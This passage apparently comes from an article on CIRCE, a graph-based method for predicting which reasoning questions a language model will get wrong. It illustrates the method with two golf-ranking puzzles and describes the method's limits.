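Two questions about a golf tournament show what the graph can add. Both give the same six clues about seven players: Amy finished last, Ana third from last and Eve third, while Eli finished above Dan, Dan above Ada, and Ada above Mel. One question asks who finished last, and Qwen3.5-9B answered it correctly in all ten attempts. The other asks who finished second from last, and the same model failed all ten times. Answering it requires filling the four remaining places with Eli, Dan, Ada and Mel in order, which puts Mel sixth.

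Forty of the 41 measurements are identical for the two questions, and the predictor based on them wrongly rated the second question as easier. The neural network predicted an 80% chance of a correct answer for the first question and 28% for the second. In the first graph, the place the question asks about is linked directly to the clue about Amy, while in the second no clue fixes the place.

CIRCE works only when a question states its constraints, and it cannot predict errors such as misreading the question. It also needs results from the model whose failures it is meant to predict. Hong and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model and benchmark, using ten answers to each of about 160 questions, and did not test whether a predictor trained on one benchmark works on another.
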